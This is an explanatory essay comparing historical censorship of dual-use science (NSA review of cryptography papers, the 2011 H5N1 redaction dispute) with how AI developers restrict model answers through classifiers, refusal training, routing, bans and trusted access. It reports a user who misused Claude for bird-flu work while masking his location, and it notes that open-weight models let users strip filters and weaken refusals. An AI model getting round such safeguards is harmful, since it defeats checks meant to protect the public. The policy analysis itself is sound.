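# Lessons from scientific publication censorship debates for restrictions on what AI models say

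## What do limits on AI answers have in common with limits on scientific papers?

Dual-use research is research with a legitimate purpose whose results could also help someone cause serious harm. Governments, journals and scientists have argued for decades over whether to withhold some of it from publication, especially in cryptography, virology and fields under export controls. AI companies and the officials who oversee them now face a similar choice about what a model may answer.

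Both kinds of limits have come up in bird flu research. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, finished reviewing two unpublished papers on the H5N1 virus. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that a researcher outside the United States had spent weeks using Claude to plan work on bird flu viruses adapting to mammals. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), automated filters had confined the work to the company's weakest models, and Anthropic then banned the account. Both cases concern gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger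 properties, here the ability of a virus to spread between mammals.

In neither case was anyone clearly trying to do harm. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, had paid for the 2011 experiments, and Anthropic did not claim that the researcher in the 2026 case meant harm. Dual-use work is usually like this. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The same methods can be used to treat people or to poison them, so the text alone does not show what a reader plans to do with it. Sometimes even the people doing the research do not know its purpose. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed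 thousands of scientists, most of whom believed that they were doing basic or defensive research.

### How to hold back a paper

There are roughly six ways to keep a piece of research, or part of it, out of general circulation.

- Classification. The government declares information secret, and people with access to it can face prosecution if they pass it on. This works mainly for information that the government itself owns or controls.
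- Prior restraint. A government order stops speech before publication. US courts rarely allow it.
- Prepublication review. Someone checks a paper for security risks before it appears. Authors may agree to this freely, or an employer or a contract may require it.
- Redaction. The journal publishes the work without some of its details, usually methods or data.
- Voluntary silence. The scientists decide among themselves not to publish. The physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues for this in 1939, when the nuclear chain reaction was in sight, and a group in Paris published anyway.
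- Export licence. The state requires permission before anyone sends technical data abroad, meaning the information needed to design, make or use a controlled item. US law also treats giving such information to a foreign national inside the country as an export, a so-called deemed export. Information already open to the public falls outside the controls, under what lawyers call the published-information exclusion.

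Classification, prior restraint and export licensing have the force of law. The other limits can rest on consent alone, as in 2011, when a review led to a request for redaction that the government passed on to authors and editors as non-binding advice. Even this was rare, and CIDRAP reported in *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* that people involved called it a first.

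Withholding information is also seldom all or nothing. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) divides the choice into content (what researchers release), timing (when they release it) and distribution (who gets it). In 2011, the US government was working on both content and distribution. Alongside the cuts to the text, NIH described plans for a mechanism to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them.

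### How to hold back an answer

An output restriction is any measure that keeps a model from giving certain answers to some or all users. Developers have more ways to restrict answers than journals ever had to restrict papers, and they can apply them at almost every stage of a model's development and use.

A developer can first limit a model's answers when choosing its training data. If the developer filters out papers on how viruses become more transmissible, the model has less information on the subject, no matter who runs it later. This also makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers, and a user can still paste such a paper into the conversation.

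A developer can instead leave the knowledge in the model and train it on examples of dangerous requests so that it learns to decline them. Models trained this way sometimes also decline harmless or legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal.

Safety classifiers are separate programs that read requests or answers and block those they flag as dangerous. To build its biology classifier, Anthropic's staff write rules about which topics are in scope, develop training examples from those rules, train the classifier on the examples and test whether it flags what it should. They also deliberately set it to block some requests that are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get past it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". How wide to make the margin is a policy choice, and it has changed a good deal. The protections that Anthropic switched on with Claude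 Opus 4 (2025) covered only certain tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the company launched the stronger Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology.

When a system blocks a model from answering, it can pass the request to a weaker model so that the user may still get an answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how this worked at the June launch. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5, and the user was notified. The same happened with suspected distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. These switches occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. In August Anthropic changed which biology requests triggered a switch, cutting biology switches by about 85% in its own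 tests, though questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Publishing has no close parallel, though a journal that answered a request for a sensitive paper with an older textbook would be doing something somewhat similar.

An AI company may not tell users when it limits an answer. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, highlighted a passage in Anthropic's launch material about people who use Claude to develop competing AI models. Anthropic planned to make Claude's answers to them less effective without any visible sign, for instance by altering the prompt before it reached the model. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Readers can normally see where a paper has been redacted, but a user who gets a silently weakened answer has no way to know that a better one existed.

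Account bans target the person and usually follow the misuse. Companies use them partly because single requests can look innocent. Anthropic describes a buyer for Russian defence customers who used Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, and the scheme wasn't apparent from any single request. A company has to keep records to catch such patterns, and Anthropic introduced a rule with Fable 5 that it would store all traffic on models of that class for 30 days.

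Trusted access gives verified users answers or models that the general public cannot get. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity, an institutional affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Approved organisations must report any misuse within 24 hours. Some programmes offer a separate model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents a biology model that organisations can use only through such a programme. Others offer the same model with fewer filters. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public can use Fable 5.1, while vetted security and life science professionals can apply for Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer filters. The US government had a similar arrangement in mind for the missing bird flu methods.

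Finally, a developer can decline to release a model at all, or release it to very few users. OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 because it worried about malicious use. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Such decisions may not last long. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that a public version followed in less than three months.

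Most of these measures work only if the developer runs the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so the developer has no account to ban and users can switch off any classifier. Only the effects of filtering the training data and training the model to refuse remain in the downloaded model, and further training can weaken the refusals.

### A publication decision beside an answer decision

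| | Scientific paper | AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Named authors | A model, in reply to a user |
| Who decides | Authors and editors, sometimes with government advice or orders | Mostly the developer |
| When | Before publication | By rule in advance, then at each request |
| How many decisions | One per paper | One per request |
| Is the audience known? | No, once the paper is out | In part, through the account |
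| Is the information available elsewhere? | Usually not, if the finding is new | Often, but not always |

The biggest practical difference may be that nobody can read an answer before it exists. The NSABB had two finished manuscripts and could argue about particular paragraphs. A developer has to decide about whole classes of answers in advance and leave individual cases to software. In 2026, a single bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, far more than any committee would read as they came in. A badly designed classifier also repeats its mistake with everyone who asks that kind of question, whereas an editor who wrongly cuts a paper makes one mistake. But the developer can revise the classifier a few weeks later, while a journal cannot take back a method once it has printed it.

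Authorship is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. Researchers choose what to say in a paper and put their names to it. With an AI answer, the user asks the question and the developer shapes the model, but neither writes the sentences. So it is unclear whose freedom a restriction limits, or whether the user's interest in receiving the answer should count as much as a researcher's interest in publishing.

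The decision in the 2011 case involved the authors, the editors of two journals, an outside board and a government department, and any of them could object in public. For AI answers, the developer usually writes and applies the rules. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to end an organisation's trusted access "in its sole discretion". Governments sometimes step in. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone until the government lifted the order at the end of the month. More often, AI companies consult federal officials voluntarily. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports growing calls to replace this voluntary consultation with formal government review.

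A developer can see a user's account, location and whole conversation so far, so in principle it knows more about its audience than a journal does. But users partly choose what the developer sees, unless it asks for the sort of proof that trusted access requires. The researcher in the bird flu case, for example, connected through a server in the United States and registered with an automatically generated username.

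People disagree most about the last row of the table. A journal paper is supposed to contain something new, while much of what a chatbot tells people is already in textbooks or on websites, which makes restricting it look rather pointless. This is less true of recent models. Anthropic tested its Mythos-class models on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The test used unpublished candidates for gene therapy, so the answers were not already online, and the models did better than specialised protein software.

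### Three arguments to test

Marginal uplift is how much a source raises a person's chance of causing harm beyond what other available sources already allow. The comparison makes the idea useful, but the result depends on what the source is compared with. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic counted as uplift only help that a malicious person could not have got elsewhere, for instance from a search engine. In the cyber section of its September misuse report, Anthropic compared the harm done with AI to the harm done without it. If three companies offer equally helpful models, each model adds almost nothing by the launch definition, because the other two are available. Compared with a world without AI, the same models might add a lot.

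With that in hand, it is possible to state the three arguments from the publication debates that people now apply to AI.

Advocates of openness argue that science works because people can read, check and build on each other's results, and that secrecy damages this even when the motive is good. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that restriction could leave control over AI advances with a few wealthy research groups and nations. Others argue that some results could do so much damage in the wrong hands that the usual presumption of openness should not apply to them. For AI, the main question is whether a private answer to one user serves the same purpose as a paper that everyone can check.

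Under the argument from added risk, a restriction is justified only if the information would make someone meaningfully more able to cause harm than they already are. That depends largely on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. If lack of that skill is the main obstacle to building a weapon, one more document adds little risk, though a model that can answer follow-up questions might add more. Assessments of this risk can also go out of date. Anthropic concluded that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but said in September 2026 that it could no longer give that assurance for its current models.

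The argument from enforceability concerns whether withholding something keeps it from people who would misuse it. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that the decision was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. Whittlestone and Ovadya describe the more general doubt that if enough people want a technology, some other group will probably build and release it. They also give the main reply, which is that a delay can be worthwhile even when the secret is bound to come out, because defenders can use the time, as when computer security researchers keep a flaw quiet until there is a patch. Whether this reply works for AI answers depends on how soon a rival's model or an open-weight one will give the same help, and on whether anyone uses the delay to build defences.

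## What happened when cryptographers were asked to submit papers for security review?

Until the 1970s, most cryptography (the making of codes) in the United States was government work. The National Security Agency (NSA) protected American messages, broke foreign ones and kept the best techniques classified. Then university researchers took up the subject. After several quarrels, the two sides agreed that authors could choose to send their papers to the NSA before publication.

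The quarrels began with public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published in 1976. In an ordinary cipher, the sender and receiver need the same secret key, so they first have to find a safe way to share it. Public-key cryptography avoids this by using one key to lock a message and a different one to unlock it. In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations compared it to a mailbox whose lock has two combinations. The owner gives out the one for putting letters in and keeps the one for taking them out. At MIT, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman soon designed a working system, RSA. In August 1977 they offered a technical report on it to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people requested a copy.

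The NSA acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material, but it still regarded their technique as classified. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, described the government's fears for a National Academies panel. Published research might lead foreign governments to adopt codes that the NSA could not break, or to notice that their existing codes were weak. It might also expose weaknesses in American codes, which stay in use for a long time. Some equipment in service in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing codes meant to last through 2030.

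### The letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium where Hellman's group would speak. Meyer warned that the IEEE and its authors might be prosecuted under arms export rules, which covered cryptographic devices and technical data about them. He wrote that "these modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect", according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

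Hellman had already asked NSA staff which areas of research to avoid, and they would not tell him. Now he asked Stanford's lawyer, who thought that publication was legal but advised against letting graduate students give the talks, since the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. The students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, stood on stage in October while Hellman presented their work. At MIT, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman stopped sending out their RSA paper until lawyers had reviewed the matter, then resumed. The government took no action. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had written on his own initiative, so the episode is poor evidence of an NSA campaign, but it does show how much a vague rule can worry people even when nobody enforces it.

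The NSA did officially request the secrecy orders that followed. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 required the Patent Office to order an inventor to keep an invention secret if the head of a defence agency believed that disclosure would harm national security. On 21 April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received such an order for a cipher device. He risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he discussed the device's principles with anyone but federal agents. The order included no reason, end date or instructions for appealing.

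The order was also hard to obey. Davida's department had been giving a technical report on the work to anyone who asked, and he had put some of the material in a grant proposal. He now had to name the people who had received the report, and he worried that he might have to prove he wasn't the source of a leak. Newspapers took up the story, and in June the Patent Office withdrew the order. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, because the material had already appeared in the open literature.

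Around the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler that three engineers in Seattle had invented for telephone and radio users. Inman approved this one himself. His reviewers had disagreed about whether the device was a threat, and he thought the agency should err on the side of security in doubtful cases. The Patent Office withdrew the order that October. Inman later complained that the inventors' publicists were using the NSA's attempt to suppress the scrambler to advertise it.

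The NSA then required a board of senior staff to approve any new request for a secrecy order, and it reduced the number of existing orders. By 1980 it had seven in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old. The House committee welcomed the change but did not accept the excuse, because the law made the head of the agency responsible for the decision.

### The fight over grants

A grant agency can influence research before there is a paper to review. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American basic research, and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over cryptographic work. NSF staff had looked for such a directive two years earlier and found none that covered research. The NSF agreed only to let the NSA comment on the technical quality of proposals. Three weeks later an NSA official thanked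 the NSF for agreeing to consider "security implications" as well. John Pasta, who ran the NSF division involved, told his superiors that he had not agreed to this and did not feel qualified to do it.

The arrangement broke down in August 1980, when an NSF official telephoned Adleman to say that the foundation would not fund parts of his proposal because of an "interagency matter". The next day Inman called and offered NSA money instead. Adleman refused because he feared that the agency might classify his results and cut off his funds if he objected. Rivest had a proposal in the same position.

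The government's explanations did not quite match. Inman told *Science* that the NSA was ready to start funding research and that these looked like good first projects. By Wallerstein's account, Inman had written to the NSF that publishing the results would probably do serious harm to national security.

The NSF funded Adleman after all, in December 1980, but with conditions. He had to tell the foundation at once about any results that might need classification, let it review them before publication, and wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest. It said they conflicted with its policy and were unnecessary, since it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. After negotiation over the wording, Rivest got his grant in September 1981.

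Reviewing a proposal means guessing what the research will find, and the NSA had already guessed wrong once. It had approved an earlier NSF grant that Rivest used in developing RSA. According to an internal NSA history, declassified in 2009 and quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

### A voluntary review

Inman wanted the government to have more power over private cryptography. In a 1979 speech quoted in Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*, he acknowledged that some people thought it had too much and said, "in candor, my concern is that the government has too little". But the NSA's attempt to get a new law failed, and Justice Department lawyers had advised in 1978 that using the arms export rules to stop academics from publishing was unconstitutional, so the remaining option was to ask for cooperation. Courts took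 up the constitutional question years later in cases about encryption software.

The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, used NSF money to set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980. Its nine members included NSA general counsel Daniel Schwartz, university administrators, and mathematicians and computer scientists chosen by their professional societies. Werner Baum, the chairman, had been chancellor at Milwaukee when Davida, who was also a member, got his secrecy order.

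At the group's first meeting, Schwartz suggested that it could make progress only by provisionally accepting that open cryptography might sometimes endanger national security. The members would have to take this on faith because the NSA could not show them the evidence, whereas the physicists who kept quiet about fission in 1940 had understood what they were hiding. At the second meeting, in May, the members voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of restraint on publication and decide later whether they wanted one. The House committee criticised them for accepting "unnameable threats" and noted that by mid-September 1980 the public members had still not received copies of the Justice Department's opinion.

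The group first considered a mandatory system in which anyone writing on cryptography, as the NSA defined it, would have to submit their papers for review. It rejected this partly because its members, who had no security clearances, could not judge how much secrecy was needed. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. Inman had likewise told Congress that regulation would not work unless the people concerned agreed to it.

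The group recommended a trial, which was to last two years. It was to work like this:

1. The NSA consults the technical societies and decides which research areas to cover.
2. It invites authors in those areas to send in their manuscripts when they submit them to a journal.
3. It returns each manuscript promptly, with any changes, deletions or delays it wants and, "to the extent feasible", its reasons.
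4. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director appoints two members and the president's science adviser appoints three.
5. The author and the journal decide what to do. Neither has to submit a paper or follow the advice.

Only Davida dissented. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as support for government controls.

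He explained his position further on television in April 1982, in The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* (1982). He showed two circuit boards, one an encryption device that needed an export licence and the other a general-purpose computer that could do the same job with the right program. Chips like the one in the computer were cheap, and several countries made them. He said that he sent his own papers to the NSA, that he expected most authors would do so if asked, and that the agency could simply join their mailing lists. He objected only to a formal procedure that might lead the agency to hold some work back.

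### Forty-six papers

Schwartz, by then in private practice, defended the scheme on the same programme. He said that researchers had submitted about 35 papers, that the NSA had blocked none, and that a few had been changed slightly with their authors' agreement. Asked whether this showed that the fears had been exaggerated, he replied that six months of formal operation was too short to tell. He said the scheme was meant to gain an incremental advantage over adversaries, since nobody expected to stop the flow of information completely. He added that researchers could not know whether their work touched on something secret unless they asked.

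William Carey, who headed the American Association for the Advancement of Science, was more worried about Inman's wider appeal for restraint across the sciences. Inman had warned that the government might impose limits if scientists did not restrain themselves. Carey thought the request was far too general. He compared research to billiards, with ideas changing as they bounce from one scientist to another, and guessed that science accounted for only 1 or 2% of the technology leakage that worried officials. The Defense Department's representative said the government did not know the proportions.

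Later in 1982 Wallerstein put the total at about 46 papers. The NSA had found national security problems in two, and in both cases the agency and the authors reached a solution that satisfied everyone. It is hard to say whether the reviews made anyone safer, because the two problems remain secret and an author determined to publish something sensitive could have skipped the review.

The NSA was not satisfied either. It worried about the precedent and about reviewing a paper for security while a journal was already considering it. Most of all, it worried that a "blockbuster", a paper reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through and do serious damage. It expected this to become more likely as more people entered the field. Forty-four harmless papers did little to address that worry, since a single paper could be catastrophic. But the most obvious candidates for a blockbuster, public-key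 cryptography and RSA, were public before the review existed.

### Would the same review work for AI conversations?

Wallerstein named three features of cryptography that made the arrangement workable and that other sciences lacked. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewer was technically expert and itself used cryptography. Few papers caused problems. An AI company that screens millions of conversations differs on all three points, though not always for the worse.

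The small size of the field is the hardest feature to reproduce. The NSA flagged about 4% of the papers it saw, and when Anthropic launched Fable 5, its filters switched somewhat under 5% of sessions to a weaker model. The rates are similar, but the NSA saw only 46 papers and so had two conversations with authors, while the same 4% rate would flag 40,000 of a million sessions. No company could discuss the wording of each answer with the user or send each complaint to a committee of five. A company could send a small sample of disputed refusals to outside experts, which would preserve part of the appeal process.

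AI companies can match only part of the NSA's expertise. They can hire virologists and security researchers, and they know their models better than any outsider does. But the NSA could compare a manuscript with the codes it was using and breaking. A company usually cannot see the classified information that would show which answer matters most, so on some subjects it needs a government's help. The NSA's expertise also did not prevent mistakes, such as the order on Davida's work, which was already public. The NSA had an interest in the outcome too, because weak foreign codes made its work easier. An AI company has reasons both to answer and to refuse, since refusals annoy customers and a disaster would ruin its reputation.

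Dangerous requests are probably rare among AI conversations too, so software that screens for them can stop far more harmless sessions than dangerous ones. If 100 sessions in a million are dangerous, a filter that catches all of them but wrongly stops 1% of the rest will stop about 10,000 harmless sessions. The NSA's readers did not have this problem because, with only 46 papers, experts could read every one and settle doubtful cases by talking to the author.

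The company has one advantage over the NSA, which saw a manuscript only if the author sent it, and often after colleagues had copies. The company can pass every request to its own service through the filter before the user gets an answer. It can't do this when people run an open-weight model on their own computers, so those people are in much the same position as cryptographers who never sent their papers to the NSA.

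### How the scheme faded

Accounts of whether researchers took part conflict. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, judged the scheme a failure that researchers had "all but officially ignored". He took the phrase from James Bamford's 1982 book on the NSA, which came out when the procedure was still new. The claim is hard to reconcile with the 46 papers submitted, in a field that produced fewer than 100 a year. Pierce also described the agency as threatening to use restrictive laws if authors did not take part, so "voluntary" is not quite accurate.

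Ten years later USACM (1994), the US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, reported that the two-year trial was still running after 14 years. The NSA had made few requests. Some authors had decided not to publish when the agency asked, and others had made small changes, but USACM found no long-term chilling effect on research. It also described a case in which the NSA apparently helped researchers, including Shamir, get a secrecy order lifted. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) also reported that the procedure remained in effect, but it relied on USACM for its assessment of the effects, so it does not independently confirm that assessment.

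Inman remembered it differently, telling Corrigan-Gibbs that the review lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. Perhaps nobody ever abolished it and people gradually stopped using it. The USACM and National Research Council histories do not give the number of papers submitted after 1982, so it isn't possible to tell when the review stopped mattering. Inman's explanation does fit Wallerstein's analysis, though, because the scheme suited a few dozen colleagues and cryptography grew beyond that group.

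The NSA could also influence cryptography without stopping anyone from speaking. Corrigan-Gibbs describes how it turned to research funding and technical standards. It had already pressed IBM for a shorter key in the Data Encryption Standard, the cipher that the government approved for unclassified use. The NSA wanted 48 bits instead of 64, and they compromised on 56. A shorter key leaves a codebreaker fewer possibilities to try, so businesses could end up with weaker encryption even though they were free to discuss it.

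### What open cryptography was worth

Although nobody in the study group had seen the internet, some people at the time foresaw the need for civilian encryption. In 1977 Hellman wrote to Stanford's lawyer that computers were creating a commercial need that had not existed in the 1940s, and that poor commercial cryptography was a threat to national security. *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981), written for the Commerce Department, based its analysis on a projection that private needs for privacy and security would grow. Wallerstein warned in 1982 that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by tampering with data, and that too much secrecy would make this harder to prevent.

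By 1991 the buyers of RSA's digital-signature technology, which lets a recipient check who sent an electronic document, included Apple, AT&T, IBM and Microsoft. By 2014, according to Corrigan-Gibbs, RSA secured most encrypted internet traffic. Patti (2026), in *RIP George Davida, veteran of the original crypto wars*, replied to a message quoting an obituary that credited Davida's victory with ushering in online banking and private email. That gives Davida too much credit. He won an important fight over secrecy, but those services depended on many other people's work, and the government withdrew the order on his device after less than two months.

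The harm from publication is harder to assess. Inman told Congress in 1980 that the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which the United States lost vital information because of publication, but he could not describe them in public. Decades later he said that the damage had been smaller than he feared. He credited this not to the review of papers but to the fact that hardly anyone outside governments wanted strong encryption at first, so foreign traffic stayed readable for longer than the NSA had expected. He also said that if he had the decision again, he would ask how quickly the researchers could get good encryption into use, and he cited the theft of F-35 fighter design data as an example of the harm weak civilian security can cause.

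Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that during the dispute he had followed his ego instead of working out what was right, though he would still have done most of what he did. The methods his side published were themselves a defence, an advantage that not all dual-use research has. A bank could use public-key cryptography to protect its customers as soon as someone built it into a product.

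## What happened when a biosecurity board asked journals to withhold methods?

A flu paper protects people less directly than a cipher does, because someone first has to use its findings to make a better vaccine or spot a dangerous virus sooner. In 2011 and 2012, scientists argued over whether two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus would help in this way, and whether the benefit justified the risk of showing everyone how to repeat the experiments.

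### Two experiments with ferrets

H5N1 had killed huge numbers of birds since 1997 but rarely infected people. By January 2012 laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them fatal. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* recounts how scientists disagreed about how much these figures showed. Peter Palese argued that the official fatality rate was too high because it counted only people ill enough to reach a hospital. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher who sat on the NSABB, replied with a colleague that blood surveys supported a rate between 30 and 80%, a range whose low end would still be catastrophic in a pandemic.

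The virus did not spread easily from person to person, and nobody knew whether it ever could. In 2006 NIH convened an expert panel, which called for experiments to find out. NIH then funded several, including one by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, panel member Robert Webster recalled that the group paid close attention to laboratory safety but that the possibility of misuse "didn't really surface".

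Both teams wanted to learn whether H5N1 could adapt to spread through the air between mammals, and which genetic changes went with that ability. If it could, health officials would have a reason to prepare, and people monitoring viruses in birds would know which changes to watch for. The teams tested their viruses on ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. Fouchier altered H5N1 itself, while Kawaoka made a hybrid of H5N1 and a milder flu virus. Each team produced a virus that spread between ferrets through the air.

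Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling it "very bad news" and describing the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The story made headlines, and it soon became known that he had submitted a full account to *Science*. Kawaoka had sent his paper to *Nature*.

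### Two manuscripts by courier

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress asked the National Academies how to handle dual-use research. A panel under the geneticist Gerald Fink listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, such as making a pathogen more virulent or a vaccine ineffective. The panel also proposed a national advisory board, the NSABB, which started work in 2005. The board mostly wrote guidelines, but NIH sometimes sent it worrying papers. The first two described the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, and the board recommended publishing both in full. Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired the board during the H5N1 dispute, later said he had some regrets about that decision.

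The editors had noticed that the H5N1 results might help someone make a weapon, and the government asked the board for advice. On 12 October 2011 couriers began delivering the manuscripts to eight members, with instructions to destroy them after reading. The rest of the board soon joined the review. Over five and a half weeks the members exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls.

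On 21 November the board recommended publishing the main conclusion, that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, without the methods and data. Approved scientists and health officials could still get the full papers. The board also wanted the authors to explain the purpose of the research and how they had protected laboratory staff and the public. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, although at least one member, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, had initially opposed redaction as a slippery slope. He changed his mind because the experiments looked too easy to repeat, and he did not want to "put a recipe out there".

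Osterholm stressed that nobody could take the papers back after publication. Members also worried that more laboratories would start working with the viruses and that one might have an accident, but this was a secondary concern at first.

Keim called the board's advice a request to postpone publication and denied that it was censorship. He told CIDRAP that the details would eventually leak, as those of nuclear bombs had, and that he hoped vaccine and drug developers would get a head start. But the board could not order anyone to use the time to develop a vaccine.

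Fouchier's team "grudgingly agreed" and sent *Science* a shortened version in December. The editors made redaction conditional on a system of controlled access, which did not yet exist. Bruce Alberts of *Science* wanted the government to produce a written, transparent plan for giving the missing information to every responsible scientist who asked for it. Philip Campbell of *Nature* also said that flu researchers needed the full details.

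### Nobody could build the access system

Keim later said that everyone hated redaction, including the authors, the people who would not get the data, and the government, "because they couldn't figure out how to do it".

The first difficulty was deciding who should have the papers. H5N1 was circulating in poultry in countries such as Indonesia, where health officials needed information about it. In 2011, after years of argument, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) had agreed on a framework for sharing flu samples and data. If the United States kept a list of people who could read the results, it might appear to want other countries' viruses without sharing what it learned from them. NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board that selective release could put the framework at risk.

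Collins said export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to quickly set up a system for sharing the full text with selected recipients. A foreign health ministry that received the text might have to give it to anyone who filed a request. Because export controls exempt public information, sending a paper to 200 chosen laboratories could be legally harder than publishing it.

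In February 2012 the WHO brought 22 experts, mainly flu researchers, to Geneva. They recommended publishing both papers in full after a delay, and concluded that sharing the details only with people who needed them was impractical. Butler, in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, quoted the biologist Richard Ebright as saying that restricting the papers would achieve little because many flu researchers had already seen them. The experts' knowledge of the subject gave their recommendation weight, but most of them worked in the field whose freedom was at stake. The legal scholar David Fidler pointed out that Keim and the US officials present still disagreed with full publication.

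In January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, but the pause lasted about a year.

### The second vote

NIH asked the board to review the papers again, and its members met on 29 and 30 March 2012. They read the revised manuscripts for two hours and then questioned the authors. They also heard unpublished data on how the virus was changing in the wild and received a classified security briefing.

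In December, news reports had described the new viruses as both lethal and easy to transmit. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) records an important clarification from one of the authors, who explained that the altered virus spread through the air but killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into their airways. Ordinary H5N1 also killed ferrets only when given this way.

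All the voting members present now supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's, provided that he made some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons.

The twelve concluded that the revised papers would not soon enable anyone to make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals. They thought the field data made the benefits clearer, since knowing particular mutations might help officials judge which strains to worry about and which vaccines to stockpile. They also feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States appeared to withhold useful health information. But they still said Fouchier should not add anything that would help someone build a virus with both properties.

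The six dissenters drew the opposite conclusion about Fouchier's virus. They thought it appeared about as harmful as the H5N1 it came from, and that the paper gave enough detail for someone to misuse it soon. They also doubted the benefits. A virus might evolve differently in nature than in a laboratory, so looking for these mutations could distract people from more important ones. They also thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. They accepted Kawaoka's paper because he had used a milder strain.

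Some members disliked the way the meeting had gone. David Relman, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said he had too little time to assess data that had not yet been peer reviewed. In a leaked letter, Osterholm complained that the organisers had chosen speakers who favoured publication. He also warned that further results Fouchier had mentioned would soon revive the same dispute. Amy Patterson, NIH's director for the board, rejected his complaints.

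The board's independence was also in question. NIH had funded the experiments, and it managed the board and funded some members' research. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who voted to publish, admitted that the thought of offending his funder had crossed his mind, but said he followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH paid for much of the country's pathogen research, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

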